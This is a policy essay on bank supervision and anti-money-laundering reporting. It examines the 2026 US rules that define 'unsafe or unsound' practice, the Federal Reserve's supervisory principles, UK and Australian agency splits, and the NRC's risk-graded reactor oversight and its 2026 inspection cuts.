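Law enforcement officials reply that nobody can know in advance which reports will matter. A report about an unknown customer may sit unread for years, then help show where the money went once that person becomes a suspect. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes Guy Ficco, head of criminal investigation at the IRS, calling the data "often the first signal" of wrongdoing and the filings "essential puzzle pieces". The agency's figures support "puzzle pieces" better than "first signal", since only 11.7% of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a report.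 In most of the others, agents already had a suspect and then found reports about that person.

This is a serious objection to Takáts's model, in which reports are useful only for deciding whom to investigate now. An agent who searches for a suspect by name loses little time to millions of reports about other people. Over-reporting does most harm when investigators look for criminals they have not yet heard of, because they depend on banks to pick out the few customers who deserve attention. So the 4% figure does not show that the other reports are worthless. Even if a large archive is valuable, the present number of reports may still be too high, because banks pay for every report and many innocent customers end up in a police database.

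### American reform in late 2026

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that banks would give more attention to high-risk customers and less to low-risk ones. If a bank had designed its programme properly, the government would generally act against it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry the programme out. Examiners could not replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. Bank supervisors would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking major action over money laundering, except in urgent cases.

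The other federal bank supervisors issued matching proposals in April, except the Federal Reserve, which followed in July. All of these rules were still proposals at the end of October, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the bureau made it final, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026), so banks could not rely on it before late 2027.

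The proposal follows part of Takáts's advice. It would make penalties for small mistakes less likely, and FinCEN would consider how much "highly useful information" a bank had given to law enforcement when deciding whether to act against it. That would give banks some reason to care about the quality of their reports. But a useless report would still cost a bank almost nothing, and a bank cannot be sure which missed reports the government will later treat as a systemic failure. The Bank of America penalty is unlikely to encourage compliance officers to file less. FinCEN would also count innovative tools such as AI in a bank's favour. These could help banks recognise laundering, but if they only made reports cheaper to write, banks would be more tempted to file too many.

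Other changes reduce paperwork more directly. In September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the department was considering higher thresholds for reports, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The $10,000 threshold for cash dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money. Raising it would remove many routine cash reports, but would not change why banks file so many suspicious activity reports. Banks are currently exempt from checking who owns a company each time it opens another account, and in November FinCEN proposed making that exemption permanent, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). It also withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect details of much smaller payments across US borders, according to Law360's *FinCEN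 Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

Although FinCEN has reduced some duties, in September it renewed an order requiring money-transfer businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of as little as $1,000.

In December the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and two regional bodies published an evaluation concluding that the United States was falling short (Appel, 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*). Two of the weaknesses were poor information about who owns companies and weak regulation of professionals outside the financial sector (PYMNTS, 2026, *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps*). In August FinCEN had permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, a duty it had already lifted provisionally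 in 2025.

Banks thus send millions of reports, while other potential sources provide little information. Takáts's model suggests that the two problems are connected. The more accurately a bank can tell suspicious transfers from innocent ones, the wider the range of fines that will make it monitor customers without reporting them all. Reliable information about who owns a company could help a bank make this distinction, and so reduce the number of reports it files merely to protect itself.

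## Narrowing bank supervision to financial risk: the United States since 2025

The proposed money-laundering rules are part of a wider effort by US regulators to limit what examiners may demand of banks. Since 2025, federal supervisors have rewritten their standards so that examiners concentrate on material financial risks, meaning threats large enough to matter to a bank's financial condition. This is the most direct attempt so far to reverse scope creep in bank supervision.

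### A legal definition of "unsafe or unsound"

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that courts had interpreted in different ways for decades. After receiving 36 comments, they issued a final rule on 27 August 2026, which took effect on 2 November. The rule covers the 986 institutions that the OCC supervises and about 2,700 that the FDIC supervises.

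Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Harm to financial condition means losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are all the CAMELS components except management.

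Horne's 1966 definition required only that abnormal loss be a possible consequence. The new definition requires it to be likely, which the agencies explain as more than "speculative or merely possible". They refused to set a percentage for "likely", a sum of money for "material" or a time limit for either.

The agencies set a lower bar for ordinary supervisory findings. An examiner may issue one if an imprudent practice could reasonably be expected to cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. This part of the rule probably matters more than the definition, because most supervision never leads to a formal order.

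An examiner who notices a weakness below that bar can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. The examiner may not ask for a plan to fix the weakness, track whether the bank has fixed it, or turn the observation into a finding merely because the bank did nothing. The agencies can still consider the underlying facts when they rate the bank.

The agencies had proposed applying the same test to individual bankers, but the final rule leaves individuals under the old standards. The agencies made this change because a loan officer at a very large bank can approve reckless loans without materially harming the bank, and could then move to a smaller bank and do the same there.

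The rule keeps the subjects that Congress added to the remit, so examiners may still issue findings for violations of banking law, including the laws on consumer protection and money laundering. The agencies intend to issue these findings only for violations that are widespread or repeated, involve misconduct by insiders, call for more than minimal repayment to customers, or have a more than minimal effect on customers or on the bank's finances or records. "More than minimal" is a lower threshold than "material", so an examiner may need to show less harm for a finding about loan disclosures than for one about a bank's funding.

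That could work against the purpose of the reform. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right about how people divide their effort, examiners who have a harder time justifying findings on financial risk may turn to legal violations, which they can prove from the files. The effect should be smaller at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, where the two agencies do not issue findings under federal consumer finance law.

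### The Federal Reserve's version

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026). In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Fed staff not to become "distracted" by processes, procedures and documentation that posed no material risk. They promised a new standard for findings, which *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) supplied in April.

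| | OCC and FDIC | Federal Reserve, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about safety | Imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm in foreseeable conditions | Significant probability of significant harm |
| Formal action for an unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent practice likely to cause material harm | Abnormal probability of abnormal harm |
| Legal form | Binding regulation | Staff memo |

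Both versions also allow action when the harm has already happened. In the Fed's memo, "abnormal" means substantially higher than normal, or significant. Examiners must estimate the probability and the harm in good faith, with enough evidence to make the estimates plausible. The memo gives two clear cases of significant harm. One is a loss that would leave the bank less than well capitalised, even if the loss appears only when its assets are valued at market prices. The other is a rapid outflow of a significant amount of cash. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) would have met the first case at the end of 2022.

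Under the memo, when a bank reports that it has corrected a problem, the examiner should also normally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm it, and should close the finding without waiting to see whether the correction lasts. If a bank discovers a serious problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, the examiner will usually make an observation instead of a finding. Findings must be specific enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is wrong and how to fix it.

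The memo also restricts horizontal reviews, in which supervisors examine the same subject at several large banks at once. A senior official must now decide that a review's benefits to safety outweigh its costs. These reviews can push every bank towards the practice supervisors prefer, but they also show when one bank differs from the rest. The British officials who oversaw Northern Rock's supervision lacked that kind of comparison.

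Some of the April changes did not favour banks. Under the October memo, Fed staff were to examine a bank that belonged to a larger group only if it was "impossible" to rely on the bank's own supervisor. The April version relaxed this to "not reasonably possible" and required examiners to assess internal auditors' work before relying on it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still judges, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), that the principles favour banks on balance. On 24 September, the Fed added guidance on further issues in its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

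### Reputation, ratings and staff

Regulators began removing reputational risk from examinations before taking up the other changes. The OCC announced in March 2025 that it would stop examining banks for it. According to Traders Union's *U.S. bank regulators remove reputation risk references from 15 guidance documents*, the OCC and FDIC made the removal binding in a rule published in April 2026, and the three agencies reissued 15 joint guidance documents without the term. Examiners can no longer cite possible bad publicity to criticise a bank for keeping a lawful but unpopular customer. They can still raise a liquidity concern if bad news might lead depositors to withdraw their money.

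In November 2025 the Fed changed its ratings for banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, which it rates separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A group used to lose its "well managed" status, and with it the freedom to make certain acquisitions and enter new businesses, if any of the three ratings was deficient. A group can now keep the status with one deficient rating, unless that rating is the lowest grade. A large bank with ample capital and liquidity but poor governance therefore has less to lose from an examiner's criticism.

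In May 2026 the council that coordinates the agencies proposed a similar change to the older CAMELS system, which would tie its ratings more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances. Under the Fed's principles, examiners already may not give the management score more weight than the others.

The Fed also decided in autumn 2025 to cut the staff of its supervision and regulation division by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. That division works for the Board in Washington, while most of the Fed's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks. The cut of about 150 jobs equals about 4% of the roughly 3,700 supervisory staff the whole system had in 2022.

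On 25 June 2026 Bowman said that the Fed had settled on a new structure for the division (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: Changes coming soon to Fed supervision and regulation*). In October she announced that the Fed would organise supervision into five regions that follow state lines, each with its own leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The Fed also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

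Clearer lines of command would address the confusion over authority that Starling found in the supervision of SVB. But reorganisations carry their own risks, as the savings and loan regulator's move to Dallas showed. If the five regions lead to fewer local offices, the research on office closures suggests that examiners will learn less about small banks.

### One finding under the new standard

Suppose a national bank has $20 billion in assets and $1.8 billion in capital, a ratio of 9%. To count as well capitalised, it needs at least 5% on this measure. It holds $6 billion of government bonds with a duration of six years, so they lose roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. Its managers are comfortable with this risk because a model predicts that depositors will stay for years even if other banks offer better rates. An examiner discovers that nobody has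 compared the model's predictions with what depositors did.

Before the rule, the examiner would probably have told the bank to test its model, in a finding much like the one SVB received. The examiner now has to show that leaving the model untested is imprudent and could reasonably be expected to do material harm. Imprudence is easier to show, since few bankers would defend an untested model. To estimate the harm, the examiner can calculate what the bonds would be worth if interest rates rose.

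| Rise in interest rates | Loss on the bonds | Capital ratio with bonds at market prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $0.36 billion | 7.3% |
| 2 percentage points | $0.72 billion | 5.6% |
| 3 percentage points | $1.08 billion | 3.8% |

Much depends on whether a three-point rise in interest rates is "reasonably foreseeable". The OCC and FDIC write that the phrase can include outcomes other than the most likely one, and that an examiner could have issued a finding on SVB's interest-rate exposure "throughout 2022". But by early 2022 the Fed was openly preparing to raise rates. In mid-2021, when SVB was still buying bonds, most Fed officials expected no increase before 2023. An examiner who raised the danger then, when the bank could have avoided much of it, would have struggled to show that it was more than speculation.

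The bank could also argue that a fall in the bonds' market price does it no harm, because if depositors stay, it will hold the bonds to maturity and be repaid in full. The examiner could answer that under the rule, harm includes damage to a bank's "sensitivity to market risk", and that a large unhedged position is such damage. The bank would reply that every bank with bonds is sensitive to interest rates. At a bank supervised by the Fed, a three-point rise would clearly cause significant harm, because the Fed's test allows losses to be measured at market prices. But the examiner would still have to show that the probability of that harm was significant, and the April memo does not specify how high that is.

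An untested model does not lose money by itself, so the examiner might do better to object to the bonds and tell the bank to hold fewer of them or hedge the risk. This would improve on the supervision of SVB, where examiners asked for better models but left the exposure alone, and it is the kind of supervision the reformers want.

Estimating the possible loss is harder at a bank with thousands of complicated trades, because the examiner may have to rely on the bank's own model, even when that model is in doubt. A bank whose models are bad enough could escape a finding because nobody can show how much it stands to lose.

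Whether examiners issue a finding also depends on the bank's size and complexity. The OCC and FDIC lower the threshold for material harm as a bank's risk increases, and look at individual business lines instead of the whole institution. The same untested model could lead to a finding at a large bank and an observation at a small one. The agencies declined to publish a table showing how this would work for banks of different sizes.

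### The case for narrowing

Bowman insists that the Fed is not narrowing its focus "but sharpening it" (Reg Report, *New ‘sharpened’ focus for Fed examiners released*, 2025). On this view, banks fail because they run out of capital or cash, so supervisors who spend time on anything that threatens neither have less time to prevent failures. The OCC and FDIC cite the bank failures of March 2023 as proof that they need to concentrate their resources on material financial risk.

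The Fed's files give this argument some support. Its staff reviewed every outstanding finding, and Bowman told Congress in June 2026, in *Supervision and regulation*, that many had concerned procedures or documentation rather than threats to a bank's safety. But "many" does not specify a proportion, and Bowman's staff decided which findings were merely procedural. SVB's liquidity findings show how hard that judgment can be. Supervisors asked the bank for better plans and stress tests, and the better stress test revealed a real shortage of cash.

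Bank managers' attention is limited too. The OCC and FDIC argue that examiners have kept findings open long after banks fixed the problems, which lengthens the list of open findings and distracts directors. Shorter lists in plain language might have helped SVB's board see what was urgent.

The OCC also expects the banks it supervises to save more than $100 million a year in total, or about $100,000 each on average. The FDIC suggests that some banks could serve customers they would otherwise have turned away for fear of an examiner's reaction.

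The reformers also argue for more openness. One commenter on the rule complained that findings had moved regulatory decisions from public rulemaking to private, bank-by-bank supervision. A bank can now cite a published standard when it appeals. The OCC has also released its internal manual on findings for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

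The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, supports the new wording, but its *Bank Supervision Unsafe and Unsound Final Rule* warns that the change may remain "largely theoretical" unless the agencies also change how their staff think and work.

### Warnings that come before losses

Critics object that weak management and poor controls appear before losses do. Michael Barr, who stayed on as a Fed governor after giving up the supervision post, opposed the change to the large-bank ratings and argued that supervisors need to act before problems show up in a bank's financial statements. Several commenters on the OCC and FDIC rule likewise wrote that if supervisors may step in only once material harm is likely, they will often be too late to prevent it.

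The OCC and FDIC replied that those who called poor procedures a leading indicator of financial trouble had not demonstrated the link, and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. The agencies offered no data either, although their records could settle the matter by showing whether banks with many findings about process later lost more money than similar banks with few. The evidence from Europe is mixed. Irish supervisors concentrated on governance and risk models and missed the property loans that ruined the banks, while the FSA trusted RBS's controls too much and rewarded the bank for them with lighter supervision.

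The "uncommitted" credit lines that Tarullo describes are an example of a risk the new standard could miss. A bank that offers them has broken no rule and lost no money, and its customers may never all draw on them at once. An examiner could still issue a finding if market stress is reasonably foreseeable and the sums are large enough. Otherwise, the examiner can only make an observation, and the bank can keep offering the lines.

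Some commenters warned that the word "likely" would stop supervisors from addressing risks that are improbable but severe. The OCC and FDIC kept the word, but the rule softens it in two ways. Findings require only a reasonable expectation of harm, and a practice can qualify if it is likely to present a material *risk* of loss to the insurance fund, even if the loss itself is improbable. The agencies give the example of a bank without proper plans for emergency funding. Such a bank may look healthy until markets are under stress.

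The insurance-fund clause may therefore be the best tool examiners have left against severe risks, but the agencies have limited it. They will not consider how difficult a particular bank would be to wind up, and they treat danger to the wider financial system separately. Much of the damage from a large bank's failure falls on people other than the bank and its insurer. The lower thresholds for large and complex banks partly make up for this omission. The Fed's principles go further and list threats to financial stability among the main things supervisors should look for.

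### Will examiners act sooner?

Bowman accepts that SVB's supervisors saw the danger and hesitated. In November 2026 she called for faster action on banking risks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*). She had already said that Starling's early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

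Parts of the reform could make supervisors more hesitant to act. Barr's staff found that SVB's supervisors already felt they needed an "ironclad" case before acting. Examiners at the Fed now have to justify a finding with an estimate of probability and harm, and those at the other two agencies with "objective facts and sound reasoning". The Fed also encourages banks to report supervisors who breach its principles, but does not invite anyone to report supervisors who failed to act on a danger.

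Parts of the principles, however, encourage examiners to act. Examiners are expected to identify threats as early as possible, report serious concerns to their superiors when existing tools don't fit, and take stronger action if a correction doesn't last. The Fed asks only that an estimate be plausible. Which parts of the principles examiners follow will depend on what happens to the first few who issue a finding on a large exposure at a profitable bank, and on whether their superiors support them.

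Staff cuts make early action harder if they remove people who would have spotted the danger. The research on supervisors' hours suggests that less attention leads to more trouble at banks, but cuts in Washington mainly remove people who write policy, oversee the Reserve Banks and advise on difficult cases. With fewer of them, decisions could be quicker, or nobody might be free to look across many banks for a new kind of risk. The reform would concentrate attention on severe risks only if supervisors gained more time by dropping minor work than they lost through the cuts. The Fed has published no figures on the time gained or lost.

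### Deregulation that outsiders cannot see

Regulators must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and defend the result when they lower a capital requirement, but examiners can stop issuing a certain kind of finding without the public seeing the change, because findings are confidential. The Fed made its changes by memo, without formal rulemaking, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it released the April version "quietly". Confidentiality once hid pressure on banks to close customers' accounts, and it can also hide the removal of pressure that protected depositors.

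Complaints from banks are unlikely to show that the reform was a mistake, because banks object when supervisors overreach but not when they miss a problem. For years, banks will be content and few people will be visibly harmed, whether or not the reform works.

The two versions may also differ in how long they last. The Fed can rewrite its principles as easily as it adopted them, and did so twice within a year. The OCC and FDIC would need another public rulemaking to repeal theirs. But because they left "likely" and "material" undefined, later officials could interpret both words more broadly without changing the text. One commenter asked for a firm definition to prevent this, and the agencies declined because they wanted examiners to use judgement.

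### What could be measured before the next shock

Bank failures are too rare to be a useful measure of the reform any time soon. Even with years of data, Eisenbach and colleagues could not reliably measure the effect of supervisors' hours on failures alone. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer supervision helped most in industry downturns, so looser supervision may do little visible harm while the economy is growing. The OCC and FDIC rule has also been in force for only about five weeks.

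A fall in the number of findings will not settle the question, because the new standards are designed to produce one. PYMNTS's *Fed's Outstanding Supervisory Findings Fall as Banks Remain 'Sound and Resilient'* reports that outstanding findings at Fed-supervised banks had already fallen in the first half of 2025, before the Fed issued its principles. The FDIC is also changing its categories. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, it is reviewing its old findings and will either relabel or close them, so counts from before and after the change would not be comparable.

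The agencies could publish more useful figures without naming any bank. The most direct would be the hours examiners spend on liquidity, interest rates, credit, technology and legal compliance, before and after the change. If the defenders are right, hours on the first three should rise in absolute terms as well as in share. The agencies could also report how long banks take to reduce a serious exposure after an examiner first notes it. They could track how many of the problems noted in supervisory observations later led to losses, and have independent examiners recheck a sample of closed findings.

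After the Dallas move and the office closures, lenders grew faster and shifted towards riskier loans well before any of them failed. Outside researchers can look for the same signs in banks' public quarterly reports, along with uninsured deposits and unrealised losses on bonds. They can also roughly compare state-chartered banks supervised by the Fed with similar banks supervised by the FDIC, because the Fed-supervised banks came under new principles about a year before the FDIC's rule took effect. The comparison would understate the effect if FDIC examiners changed their habits as soon as their agency proposed the rule.

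## Other ways to keep supervisors on severe risks

American bank regulators have changed what examiners may demand of banks, but the same agencies still cover nearly the same subjects. Other designs change which agency does the work, how it ranks problems, which firms it spends most of its time on, or how much time it can spend on new duties.

### Separate agencies

In April 2013 Britain split the FSA's work between two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The FCA supervises how those firms treat customers and does both jobs for most other financial firms. Each regulator has its own staff and leaders, so a mis-selling scandal no longer takes prudential supervisors away from banks or fills their board's agenda.

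The split does not help when prudential tasks compete with each other, as they did when Basel II occupied the FSA's specialists. Its results are also hard to judge. No large British bank has failed since 2013, but banks now hold far more capital than in 2007, and the PRA has not faced a crisis as severe as that of 2008.

Agencies with clear remits can also miss a danger that spans several of those remits. In September 2022 the price of British government bonds dropped sharply. Many pension schemes had invested in these bonds through funds that used borrowed money, and the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. One regulator oversaw the pension schemes, the FCA oversaw the asset managers, and authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg oversaw many of the funds. The 2013 split did not create this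 gap in oversight, since pensions already had their own regulator.

The opposite problem is duplication, because a British bank answers to both regulators, and they may ask about the same weak controls for different reasons. The law requires the two to coordinate, and the PRA can stop the FCA from taking an action that might threaten financial stability.

Under Australia's similar model, conduct failures have repeatedly become prudential problems. In 2017 the country's anti-money-laundering agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the largest Australian bank, over tens of thousands of late reports. The prudential supervisor then commissioned an inquiry, which found that financial success had made the bank complacent about other risks. After the inquiry, the supervisor required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. In 2019 a public inquiry into misconduct recommended that Australia keep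 its separate prudential and conduct supervisors but require them by law to share information.

In 2011 the United States moved only one subject, consumer finance at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, to the separate Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The case of Wells Fargo, whose employees opened accounts without customers' permission, shows that neither a combined nor a separate agency guarantees attention. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) later found that its examiners had learned in 2010 of 700 internal complaints about sales practices, when they still oversaw both consumer protection and financial soundness, and it found no sign that they had followed up. In 2016 the Bureau, the OCC and the city of Los Angeles all penalised the bank over the unauthorised accounts.

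A separate agency is also easier to weaken. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff. If such an attempt succeeds, prudential supervisors may have to take the work back or leave it undone.

### New objectives for the PRA

Separating the agencies did not stop the PRA's remit from growing. Parliament soon gave the PRA a secondary objective of promoting competition. In 2023 Parliament added a second, advancing the economy's international competitiveness and growth, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA publishes 2024/2025 secondary competitiveness and growth report* (2025). "Secondary" means the PRA must promote growth only in ways compatible with keeping firms sound. In July 2026 David Bailey, the PRA's head of policy, repeated that growth must not come at the expense of stability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes speech on the role of research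 in prudential regulation* (2026).

An objective's legal rank may not determine how much attention it gets. The PRA publishes measures of its progress on growth, listed in *Accountability of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2026), but nobody can count the failures it has prevented. Politicians also ask about growth more often. In 2025 a Treasury minister began formal performance reviews with the PRA's chief executive and asked about the growth objective in particular. A House of Lords committee complained that the PRA and FCA lacked "a clear understanding of the cumulative burden of regulation", according to City AM's *City regulators' growth mandate 'pointless' without major reform*. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that this pressure will shift effort toward growth. The objective could still help if it led the PRA to drop tasks that do little for safety. There is no public evidence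 yet that it has drawn supervisors away from severe risks.

### Ranking findings by the risk of an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed system for ranking what inspectors find. Its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, gives each finding a colour based on how much the fault raised the risk of damage to the reactor's core. The current thresholds come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026).

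| Colour | Added risk of core damage, per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Over 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Over 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Over 1 in 10,000 |

The thresholds are ten times stricter for the risk of a large, early release of radioactivity. Only faults caused by the operator's poor performance count.

Suppose a reactor normally has a 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage each year, and this rises to 10 in 100,000 while a backup pump is broken. If bad maintenance leaves the pump broken for three months, the added risk is a quarter of the difference, or 2 in 100,000, and the finding is yellow. If the operator repairs the pump after a week, the added risk is about 1.5 in a million and the finding is white. If the operator repairs it after three days, the finding is green.

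The NRC combines the colours with indicators that operators report, such as unplanned shutdowns, and places each reactor in one of five columns that determine how much extra inspection it receives. Reactors in the first column get only the standard inspections, and those in the fifth must shut down. One or two white findings are enough to move a reactor to the second column.

The previous system graded each plant in a few broad categories every year or two. The NRC now describes it as inconsistent, highly subjective and not transparent. It also did little to force improvement. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent eight of the system's last ten years on a list of problem plants, according to *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry.

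The new system separated serious findings from minor ones. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) counted more than 4,000 findings from 2001 to 2005. About 97% were green, the least serious rating, while 86 were white and 12 were yellow or red. A manager with 40 green findings and one yellow one knows which to fix first, whereas SVB's managers had little such guidance.

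### The hole at Davis-Besse

An inspector can grade a fault only after someone finds it. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC considered the incident the closest any US reactor had come to a meltdown since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Yet its ratings for the preceding year put Davis-Besse among the country's best plants.

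The NRC's review found that managers had sent inspectors to worse-rated plants in the region because they thought Davis-Besse was performing well. Inspector posts at Davis-Besse went unfilled for long periods, and the plant received unusually few inspection hours in 1999. With fewer inspections, the NRC found fewer problems, and the plant kept its good reputation. This pattern began before the new system, so the colours did not cause it, but they had not corrected it after two years of use. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the NRC should have identified the corrosion but lacked accurate information about the plant.

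The Union of Concerned Scientists also suspects that the NRC adjusts the colours of findings to suit the number of inspectors available. Insiders told the group that managers once changed a proposed yellow finding to green because they had nobody free for the extra inspections. The group's other evidence is weaker. In an average quarter, each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside the first column, which the group suggests was all its staff could handle. But the regions had similar numbers of reactors. If the problem reactors had been spread in proportion, the regions would have had about six, seven, five and five, and the actual figures were six, six, six and five.

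GAO criticised the NRC's oversight system for being slow to recognise early signs of decline. The NRC had hesitated to assess safety culture (whether a plant's staff and managers take safety seriously) because it considered this a matter for management. Some in the industry warned that inspectors' judgements about culture would be too subjective. Bank supervisors face the same dispute over whether to judge management or wait for measurable harm.

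Minor findings can give early warning. A 2019 piece in Nuclear Plant Journal argued that green and white findings can precede more serious trouble, using the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts as its main example. Pilgrim spent the system's entire first decade in the best column and later fell to the fourth. A supervisor who used severity grades to discard minor findings rather than rank them would miss such signs.

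This system would be hard to copy for banks. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails and what happens next, but nobody can calculate how much an untested model adds to a bank's chance of a run. The new US standard of material financial risk ranks problems much more crudely, by setting a threshold below which examiners cannot issue most findings.

### Fewer inspections since 2026

The NRC is now reducing the inspections its grades depend on, under a new programme its commissioners approved on 25 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports cuts of about 38% in resources for safety inspections and 50% in those for security inspections. Safety and security inspections previously took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors.

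NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) makes the case for the cuts. Events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns by about half, while inspection hours fell by only 7%. Counts of these events and shutdowns are better measures than a count of findings, because a shutdown happens whether or not an inspector is present. But they don't show how much of the improvement was due to inspections. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* also calls the comparison of inspection hours misleading, because the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 before falling again.

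NRC staff also considered how many findings each procedure produced per hour. This is a risky way to judge work on severe accidents, because a plant's emergency plans may go unused for 40 years and then matter more than anything else. Nilsen's CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency*, found that the deepest proposed cut, 56%, was to inspections of emergency preparedness. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended cutting such programmes on the grounds that they were mature and "don't yield a lot of findings".

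The commissioners treated one inspection that had grown too broad more carefully. Every two years, a team from outside the plant checked whether the operator was finding and fixing its own problems. Staff wanted to abolish this inspection, which had produced no finding above green in ten years. Crowell agreed that it had suffered "excessive scope creep", because after each incident the NRC had added the lessons to this procedure instead of making a more targeted correction, but he valued the independent check. The commissioners kept the inspection but reduced it to every three years, with two fewer inspectors, and limited it to the operator's system for correcting faults. Even a focused inspection can fail, though, as the same kind of check had approved Davis-Besse's system a year before workers found the hole.

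Crowell also warns about dilution. Inquiries into Three Mile Island found that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to give enough attention to those already running. Many companies now want licences for new reactors. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners told staff to prepare regional inspectors to help with licensing as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". Severity grades cannot prevent this shift, because they rank problems within the inspection programme but do not determine its size.

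By 2028 the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards and will instead observe while operators run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commissioners have asked for a review of all the changes together and said staff could restore inspections if safety declined. However, inspectors with the right experience may have left by then.

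### More supervision for the largest firms

Supervisors can sort firms into tiers by size and supervise most intensively those whose failure would do the most damage. The leading example is the Federal Reserve's special programme for eight US banking groups. Its committees let supervisors compare those banks and hear about risks from outside their own examinations. Tarullo thinks this makes them more likely to discover new dangers than supervisors in the programmes for other banks. But extending the programme to thousands of other banks would require many more experienced staff than the Fed could realistically hire, and the OCC and FDIC do not have research departments comparable to the Fed's.

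Tiers keep small firms from drawing supervisors' attention away from large ones, but a firm just below the cutoff can still do great damage. SVB was the 16th largest US bank at the end of 2022, yet the government took extraordinary measures to protect the rest of the banking system when it failed. Supervisors can also neglect firms in the top tier, as the FSA did with Northern Rock, which it had classed as "high impact".

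Julia Black and Robert Baldwin (2012) point out in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that most firms fall into the low-risk group, so a supervisor needs a plan for them even if it concentrates on the highest-risk firms. A low rating may be wrong or out of date, and many small risks can add up. A companion article, *When risk-based regulation aims low: a strategic framework*, sorts firms by the nature of the risk and the nature of the firm, so a careless firm with a small risk may get closer attention than a careful firm with a similar risk.

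*Really Responsive Risk–Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) argues that supervisors must also adjust to change, to firms' attitudes and to how well their own supervision is working. A rating given three years ago may be a poor guide to a bank that has since tripled in size. Some random visits to lower-tier firms would help, because their timing would not depend on ratings that might be wrong. The NRC's standard inspections serve a similar purpose, since every nuclear plant gets them however good its record.

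Baldwin and Black (2016) emphasise in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that where to draw the line is partly a political choice. Supervisors who rank thousands of small losses below one possible catastrophe are deciding whose losses matter most. Victims of a firm like London Capital & Finance may reject that decision, and after a scandal politicians may force supervisors to reverse it.

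### Time that other duties cannot take

One proposal would protect examiners' time directly by exempting a few staff from the list of priorities so that they can look for dangers nobody has named. In a team of ten, for example, two people might spend a year this way and report to someone who does not write the list. Managers would find it hard to tell whether these staff were doing good work or none, and would be tempted to reassign them in an emergency, as SEC managers reassigned the staff examining Madoff.

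The NRC's resident inspectors come closest in practice. The NRC stations at least two at every operating plant, and its staff assumed this would continue before they considered any cuts. But the rule does more to keep inspectors at the plant than to keep their time free, and the 2026 changes give them some work that regional specialists used to do. The rule also works only if the posts are filled, and the NRC did not always fill them at Davis-Besse.

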